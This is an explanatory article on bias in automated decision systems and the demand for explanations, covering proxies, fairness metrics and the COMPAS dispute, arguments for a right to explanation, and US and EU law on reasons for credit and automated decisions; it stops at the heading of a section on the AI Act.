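# Explanation and fairness in automated decisions: why explanations are demanded and how they are used to find bias

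## How automated decisions discriminate and what counts as an explanation

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes or recommends a decision about a person. Banks use them to approve loans, employers to screen job applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Many of these systems rely on machine learning. A developer gives a computer records of many past cases, and the computer fits a model, which is a rule that links the details of each case to its result. The organisation applies the model to new people.

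Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether an automated decision system wrongly disadvantages people who share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. Research on explainable AI develops ways to tell people how a model arrives at its results. The two fields overlap because a person affected by a decision can rarely tell from the decision alone whether discrimination played a part.

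### Where the bias comes from

A model can disadvantage a group even if nobody who built it meant any harm. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that such discrimination almost always emerges from the process without any programmer choosing it, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. They also went through the process step by step in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

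A model can learn to discriminate from its labels, the recorded results it is trained to predict. Suppose an employer has for years turned down graduates of women's colleges and historically black colleges. A model trained on those hiring decisions will mark down the same graduates. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) raises the problem that the usual accuracy checks will not catch this. Developers test a model on records they held back from training, and those records contain the same prejudice, so a model that copies it faithfully scores well. Correcting the labels is also hard, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

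The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has made an allegation of this sort against the student loan company Earnest Operations, with which it announced a settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). For some years, Earnest's staff could override its model's recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so. The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that Earnest later designed another model, in part or in whole, to replicate earlier lending decisions. Earnest denies the allegations.

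Unrepresentative data cause a different problem. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a firm with few older employees. If the older employees who excel have different credentials from the young ones who do, the model has too few cases to learn which credentials predict success among older workers, and it will favour those of the young. More records do not always help, because they may lack enough detail. For example, a model that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will miss able people who did not attend a well-known one, and some protected groups attend those universities at lower rates.

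A developer also has to choose a target, a measurable stand-in for what the organisation wants to know. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a badly chosen target in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used a commercial score that predicted patients' future health costs to pick those with complex needs for extra help. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and their scores were lower. Among patients whom the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model may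 have predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong target if the hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients. If they only wanted to save money, the objection is to that aim rather than to the choice of target.

The last source of bias is the proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without being one. The software company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. American cities are racially segregated, so this distance can also track race, and Evolv left it out of its model. But Earnest included the average loan default rate of the college an applicant attended. The Attorney General's Office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

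Deleting the protected attribute from the data does little about proxies. Many inputs correlate slightly with sex or race, and a model with enough of them can infer the attribute almost as accurately as if the developer had supplied it. Deleting the proxies as well raises a problem that Barocas and Selbst leave open. There is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation makes an input unacceptable, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it despite the correlation.

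### An invented lender

An invented example shows the effect of a proxy. A lender receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. It gives each applicant 2 points for a high income and 3 for living in a favoured postcode, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. Half of each group has a high income, but 60 people in group A live in a favoured postcode, compared with 42 in group B. Within each group, income and postcode are independent.

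| Applicant has | Score | Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income and favoured postcode | 5 | Approve | 30 | 21 |
| Favoured postcode only | 3 | Approve | 30 | 21 |
| High income only | 2 | Reject | 20 | 29 |
| Neither | 0 | Reject | 20 | 29 |

The lender never asks applicants which group they belong to. It still approves 60 people from group A and 42 from group B, although the two groups have the same incomes. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For group B it is 42/60, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold that US agencies use as a rule of thumb.

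### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that might apply here. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The invented lender does not commit disparate treatment unless somebody chose the postcode rule to keep group B out. The approval counts alone are not enough to determine whether the lender causes disparate impact.

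In a US employment case based on disparate impact, the complainant first shows that a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, but the complainant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Barocas and Selbst doubt that this procedure handles proxies well. A complainant can challenge an inaccurate model for failing at its job, but when a model uses an accurate proxy, the employer can cite its accuracy as the justification, even if the pattern it found results from earlier discrimination. In August 2025, the National Law Review noted that the federal government had stopped using disparate impact analysis to bring fair lending cases, while states such as Massachusetts continued to use it.

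The two prohibitions can conflict. A developer must not take the protected attribute into account if they are to avoid disparate treatment, but they have to use it to avoid disparate impact, since nobody can correct a gap between groups without knowing who is in them. Cofone calls this a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* and proposes altering the training data to resolve it.

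### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have expressed equal treatment in formulas. Here, G is a person's group, S is the score, D is the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y is whether the predicted event later occurs (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that gets a yes.

Demographic parity requires

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

In words, all groups receive the decision at the same rate. The invented lender fails, with 60% against 42%.

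Equal error rates require both

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The upper line compares false positive rates, the share of people who get a yes among those for whom the event does not occur. The lower line compares false negative rates, the share who get a no among those for whom it does occur. Together, the two lines mean that each error rate is the same in every group.

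Calibration requires, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same chance of the event, whichever group they belong to. We cannot check the invented lender for calibration or equal error rates because the example does not include who would have repaid.

### The COMPAS dispute

All three measures sound like things a fair system should satisfy. A public quarrel in 2016 made it plain that they conflict. COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which the company Northpointe sold to US courts. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked up who faced a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and gives these results:

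| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share who reoffended among those with higher-risk scores | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied with the figures in the bottom row, which show that Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity and distinguishes it from calibration. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, showed that COMPAS met the calibration standard too. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking the perspective of its customers, mainly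 judges, and that things looked very different to the people wrongly marked as future criminals.

Chouldechova proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk predictions that come true, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Of all the people in the group, a share p × (1 − FNR) reoffend and had a higher-risk score. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a higher-risk score who do not reoffend. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

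FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. Suppose COMPAS had its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% for both races. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rates would still be about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported therefore follows from the base rates.

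Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. Scores can meet all these conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one standard over another.

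The base rates may also be unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the error rates central to ProPublica's story. A more serious concern is that Y records a new arrest rather than a new crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, both the label and every row of the table are biased.

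Later work has looked for flexibility within these limits, such as setting a separate cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cutoff brings its false positive and false negative rates to about 27%, which makes its false positive rate equal to the first group's. By Chouldechova's equation, however, a positive prediction at those error rates is correct about 73% of the time where the base rate is 50%, but only about 54% of the time where it is 30%. Separate cutoffs also closely resemble disparate treatment.

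*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that, on the COMPAS data, methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total, whereas more accurate models had less total unfairness. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), when base rates differ between groups, only a classifier that decides at random can satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that some rule can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity if people change their behavior in response to it, but proving that such a rule exists falls far short of providing one that a court could use. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria, however long, can certify a system as fair.

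### Kinds of explanation

ProPublica could measure the gap in error rates without knowing how COMPAS worked, but it could not find out what caused the gap. Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions and treated the calculation as proprietary, so, as ProPublica reported, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be behind the disparity. Other models are so complicated that even their developers cannot follow how the inputs combine. People call both kinds of model black boxes.

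An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and follow directly. The invented lender's model, with two weights and a cutoff, is an example. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using such models instead of black boxes wherever the stakes are high. But a readable model can still be unfair. Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard with inputs and weights that people chose by hand, and the inputs included the disputed college default rate.

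A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The method might feed the model slightly altered applications, record how the output changes, and summarise the pattern in a simpler form. That summary can be wrong, and a person affected by a black-box model's decision has no independent way to check its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does.

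An explanation can also cover either the whole model or a single decision. The invented lender could explain its whole model by saying that it approves people in favoured postcodes and rejects the rest. A letter explaining one decision might tell an applicant with a high income and the wrong postcode that she scored 2 points for income and none for her address, and needed 3. The lender could truthfully send that same letter to 20 people in group A and 29 in group B. It would not mention group, and a recipient in B could not work out from it that the lender had rejected 58 of her group and 40 of the other. Even with the explanation of the whole model, a reader would need to know who lives where to see the disparity.

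## Why fairness is thought to require explanation

People who want fairer decisions often demand explanations, even though a truthful letter like the invented lender's can leave a disparity hidden. Some want to find discrimination, and others want to challenge a decision. Still others think respect requires giving people reasons, or that those with power must justify how they use it.

These demands involve different meanings of fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses a division from research on justice in organisations. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, procedural fairness concerns the process behind the decision, and informational fairness concerns what the organisation tells people about both. The invented lender raises a distributive question by approving more people from one group than from the other,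 and a procedural question by giving points for a postcode. If it keeps the points secret, it also raises an informational question, which is the only one of the three that publishing the points would settle.

### Finding discrimination

Organisations ought to find and correct discrimination in their decisions. According to the detection argument, they cannot do this without knowing how their systems reach those decisions, so they need systems that somebody can explain. Deck and colleagues quote the researcher Leslie, who called such understanding "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness".

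The philosopher Krishnan disagrees that fairness requires explanation. She argues that statistics on outcomes are enough to identify bias, and that developers can also reduce bias without explaining the model (recounted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*). ProPublica's outside analysis of COMPAS supports her claim about identifying bias.

Her objection is less convincing about correction. Suppose another lender ignores postcodes and approves everyone with a high income, and that 60 of its 100 applicants in group A and 42 of its 100 in group B have high incomes. Its approval counts are the same as the invented lender's. The invented lender could close its gap by ignoring postcodes and approving people on income alone, which would give it 50 approvals in each group. The income-only lender has no such easy fix, because it already does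 this. Anyone who sees only the approval counts cannot tell the two lenders apart. An auditor who also had the applicants' incomes and postcodes could, but would already be close to explaining the rule.

Buijsman hopes that explanations will allow more targeted fixes for bias, but he admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because even when developers know the cause, they can often do little except retrain the model on different data.

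### Challenging a decision

The contestation argument is that people should be able to challenge a decision that may be wrong, and they cannot do so effectively without knowing its grounds, so whoever makes the decision must disclose them. As a participant in the study *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and *The explanation dialogues* (2025) argues that this right seems to presuppose an explanation.

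How much a person needs to know to correct a mistake depends on the mistake. If a bank has recorded the wrong income, the applicant only has to see the data, but if the data are right and the reasoning is bad, she has to know the reasoning. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and many received debt notices by mistake. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

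A person can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation of it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and this was enough evidence for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

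Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have complained. Non-experts often cannot see what is objectionable about an input. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer takes the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that its value as a sign is doubtful. She needs to know the employer's reasons for using it. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly complain that current methods describe how a system works and neglect justification.

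Vredenburgh is right that a bare fact does little for most people. But Behm had a lawyer, which others lack, and a fuller explanation would not have given them one. Vredenburgh accepts that explanations need support and wants them to come with free experts and advocates. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, are more doubtful and fear that the search for a right to explanation in EU data protection law may be a distraction or may encourage a "transparency fallacy". They see more promise in other parts of the law, including impact assessments and certification, which do not rely on each rejected person bringing a complaint.

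### Reasons owed out of respect

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain, an objection that would apply even if every firing had been correct.

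Vredenburgh develops this kind of complaint into an argument for a right:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within powerful institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Planning requires a causal explanation, which tells people what they generally have to do to get the result they want. Having a say and holding decision-makers to account require a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. Neither kind of explanation has to describe a model's inner workings.

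Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that opacity can undermine people's control over their own lives. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty.

Vredenburgh's argument is weakest on cost. An explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what mattered in the decision, while an accurate one may be too complicated for them to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would help, but it would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level account of the rules and providing experts to help people apply it, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. How much detail people are due depends on the stakes. Where an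 institution imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. Where it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, think a general right to explanation would still be too burdensome. In some decisions, people can't state the criteria in advance and have to discover them as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full, checkable explanations in such cases would make the decisions worse, whether a person or a machine makes them. They accept that an explanation may still be needed for legality, fairness or trust. Their objection applies less to a benefits office, where the eligibility rules are already written down. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject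 the right in most cases. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

It is also unclear how much accuracy an organisation must give up to get a model that people can understand. Buijsman cites several studies that did not find a clear trade-off.

### Power and legitimacy

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the individuals whom a decision affects. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community. In his view, computer systems concentrate power. People could once influence bail decisions in many parts of the United States only through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but the head of Northpointe could do so by telling the company's engineers to prefer one understanding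 of fairness to another.

Lazar argues that good results are not normally enough to justify power. Those who have power must also follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, and be authorised by the people they have power over. The public must be able to check that both conditions are met. If citizens had no way of finding out whether a state with good aims used its power properly, they could not hold it to account, and Lazar thinks they would not be the equals of those who govern them. Citizens are in a similar position when officials rely on a system that nobody can explain to them, so officials must be able to explain the systems they use.

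An official could give a perfect explanation of an unjust rule. Lazar can accept this, because he treats a justified aim as a separate requirement. The public may also be able to check on power without understanding the model, which is a harder problem for him. Loi and colleagues, and Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish a system's goals, how they translated those goals into a design, how well the system performs, what biases it has, and whether human oversight works. Buijsman now says that such information allows people to protest a system as a whole, but not to challenge the reasoning in their own case.

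That reply applies to the contestation argument. For public oversight, which is Lazar's concern, such published information might be mostly sufficient. It would still leave at least one gap, because averages cannot show that a system treats like cases alike. Two similar people can receive different decisions even when the totals for their groups look fine.

### The double-standard objection

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer may not know why one applicant seemed reliable to her and another did not. The ethicist London, whose argument Buijsman discusses, asks why AI should be held to a standard that people don't meet. Doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and a hospital that chose a clearer but less accurate system would miss some diseases. Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions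 than for similar policies elsewhere.

Vredenburgh avoids the charge of a double standard by applying the right to explanation to any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, whether or not it uses algorithms. Vredenburgh adds that algorithms are easier to explain than bureaucracies, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for bureaucracies.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein have argued that algorithms may be easier to examine than people. An investigator could run the invented lender's 200 applications through its model again with different postcodes and see which decisions changed, but could not test a loan officer's past decisions this way. This is a good reason to ask more of algorithms, but it does not show that each applicant needs an explanation. It mainly supports giving investigators access to models, which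 companies such as Northpointe may refuse.

Having to explain decisions may improve a machine's decisions less than a person's. A judge who has to write down her reasons may notice that one of them is weak and change her mind. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) identifies better decisions as one of four purposes of giving reasons in law, alongside due process, human agency and the authority of the decision-maker. It concludes that explaining a prediction machine does little to improve its decisions.

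Buijsman defends the demand for explanation by pointing out that a person usually has the final say in high-stakes decisions and has to judge when to follow the AI system. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and put in less effort. A more accurate system therefore does not ensure better decisions. Buijsman expects good explanations to help people notice a system's mistakes, although he concedes that the common kinds have brought little or no improvement in most experiments.

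He concludes that what matters is whether somebody can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays any claim with a high enough score. An employee examines the rest without help from AI, so anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from a person. This meets much of the demand for respect and for a way to contest decisions, but it could still hide discrimination. If the system paid group A's claims more readily, group B would face more scrutiny, and rejection letters would not reveal it.

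### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Deck and colleagues examined what researchers claim explanation can do for fairness. They searched a publication database and a preprint archive for articles on both subjects from 2016 to September 2022, and narrowed 1,003 records to 122. They then followed citations from and to these articles, which brought the total to 175. They extracted the claims in each article, noted what evidence supported them, and grouped similar claims into seven types.

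| Claim about explanation | A difficulty that Deck and colleagues raise |
|---|---|
| It helps achieve fairness, of no specified kind | A transparent model can be unfair, and statistics can show some kinds of fairness without it |
| It lets people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | A model that gives a protected attribute little weight can still produce unequal outcomes |
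| It lets people trace the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about what counts as unfair |
| It lets people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups from a model can make it worse for a minority |
| It informs people's judgement of fairness | Explanations can mislead, even when nobody intends it |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system |
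| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods do not give them the information they need |

Three of the seven are versions of the detection argument. Contestation and self-advocacy come under informing people's judgement, and none of the seven is about legitimate power.

Deck and colleagues found that claims about explanation and fairness were often vague, often lacked a stated moral basis, and often went beyond what current methods can do. The literature as a whole may be even vaguer, because they excluded articles too vague to yield any claim.

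The lack of a moral basis matters most when researchers treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair without saying why. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests for college. Applicants with money can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. A model that uses group membership could adjust for this. Knowing that a model uses race is therefore not enough to determine whether it is unfair.

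### Bias in the system and inequality in society

Even when an explanation exposes something unfair, it may not be clear who should correct it. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes two cases, using terms from the mathematician Paola Lopez. Socio-technical bias arises when inequality distorts the data, so that they no longer represent what they should. Societal bias arises when the data are accurate but the society they describe is unjust. The paper illustrates the difference with two fictional letters, each listing the three inputs that most influenced a rejection.

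In the hiring letter, a technology company tells an applicant that she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and has not programmed in Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender. Fahimi and colleagues suppose that the model learned to prefer men because most of the CVs in its training data came from men. They class this as socio-technical bias. The company can rebalance its data, and the applicant can use the letter to support a discrimination claim.

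In the credit letter, a bank tells a customer that she opened her oldest checking account ten years ago, owns four credit cards and has no property loan. The letter doesn't mention gender, but the absence of a property loan can be a proxy for it because discrimination has historically left women with less property than men. A customer who doesn't already know this cannot learn it from the letter. Fahimi and colleagues call this societal bias because they regard a property loan as a lawful and accurate sign of financial reliability. They propose changing who owns property, which a bank cannot do by adjusting its model.

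Fahimi and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain. The hiring model could also be said to reflect society accurately, since men do hold most technology jobs. Calling the bias societal does not excuse the bank, either. The default rates of different colleges may well reflect real inequality among their former students, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office still objected when Earnest used them. Fahimi and colleagues accept that an institution may sometimes have to stop using a system even if its data are accurate.

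They also recommend that people share their letters with civil society organisations, because one person rarely has the knowledge, money or influence to act alone. In the case of the invented lender, an organisation that collected all 49 letters about a high income and the wrong postcode, and asked the recipients which group they belonged to, would find 29 from group B and 20 from group A. With the number of applicants from each group, it could show that the postcode rule was denying group B more loans.

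## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

Lenders in the United States have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before banks used machine learning. European lawmakers introduced requirements to explain decisions later, through data protection law. The laws differ in who can demand reasons and what the reasons must contain, and only some of the lawmakers were mainly concerned with discrimination.

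### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of reasons. The Senate committee called this right "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation" in its report. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also hoped that applicants would learn where their credit fell short and correct any mistakes in the lender's information.

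Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. These rules apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

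### How a score becomes a reason

Companies that produce credit scores keep numbered lists of standard reasons, called reason codes. Code 32 on one list means the applicant's card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. To choose the codes for a letter, the lender has to work out which inputs lowered the applicant's score the most, which requires a baseline to compare her with.

Under the commentary, a lender may choose its reasons by either of two methods, or by any other that gives substantially similar results. In both, the lender subtracts the applicant's points for each input from the average for that input, and the inputs with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. One method averages over all applicants, and the other over only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

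The choice can change the reasons given in the letter. An applicant to the invented lender might have neither a high income (worth 2 points) nor a favoured postcode (worth 3 points). The pass mark is 3, so applicants who only just pass have a favoured postcode but not a high income.

| Input | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
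| Income | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 3 | 3 |

Under the first method, her letter lists two reasons, postcode and then income, while under the second it lists only postcode. The second letter is arguably the better guide, because a high income alone would have brought her to 2 points and the lender would still have rejected her.

This arithmetic works because each input in a scorecard has its own points. In many machine learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there are no separate points to subtract. Lenders instead use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the result. Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, warned lenders that they must give specific reasons even when their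 models are complex.

### When a true reason hides a proxy

Under the commentary, the lender must name inputs that the system actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why the input counted against the applicant. The invented lender could therefore give only "postcode" as its reason. If it used the second method, it would send that same reason to everyone it rejected, in either group.

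The Senate committee's theory of deterrence works much better against disparate treatment than against reliance on proxies. A lender that deliberately turns down Black applicants has to admit it or invent another reason, and an investigator can check whether white applicants with the same supposed fault got loans. But a lender that relies on a proxy can truthfully give its actual reason. It may not know that the input is a proxy, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage applications.

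### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

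Recital 71, a paragraph in the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards, but Article 22 itself does not mention explanation. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. The same recital calls on organisations to prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health and other characteristics. So the drafters considered discrimination but, unlike the Senate committee, did not present explanation as the main remedy for it.

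Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR are binding and require whoever controls the data to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Much of the argument has been about what those words mean.

Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They also worried about proxies. Article 22 restricts decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. If the restriction covers only the sensitive data themselves, a developer can comply and still use postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin. If it also covers everything that correlates with sensitive data, there may be little data left to use.

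Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that legislators had considered a right to explanation in the binding text but had taken it out. They also distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time an organisation obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so the "logic involved" can only mean the general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words, and they argued that the meaning should be the same there.

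Article 15 is the weak point, because a person can use it after the decision. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it should at least help her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. Someone who knows only how credit scoring works in general would struggle to contest her own score.

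### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice settled the main question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer's creditworthiness was too low. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result, but the agency resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

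The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, concisely and in a form the customer could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an organisation might comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the organisation claims its trade secrets are at risk, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

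Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that the right exists, although, as their critics said, Article 22 doesn't spell it out. The court found the right in Article 15 and used Article 22 and recital 71 to support that reading. The right is still limited to solely automated decisions, but the court had already loosened that limit in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation when another company refuses someone a contract.

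An applicant to the invented lender would learn more under this ruling than under Regulation B. She could find out how her postcode affected the decision and that a different one would have got her the loan. But the right concerns her own data, and the lender would not have to tell her how often it approves each group.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. For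 now, the existing Articles 15 and 22 apply.

Two narrower laws go further than the GDPR. A 2016 French act entitles people to ask public bodies how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and what data, parameters and, where appropriate, parameter weights it used. The act applies even when the algorithm only assists an official. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies such as delivery apps to give workers written reasons when an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend their account or refuse them pay. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

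### The AI Act

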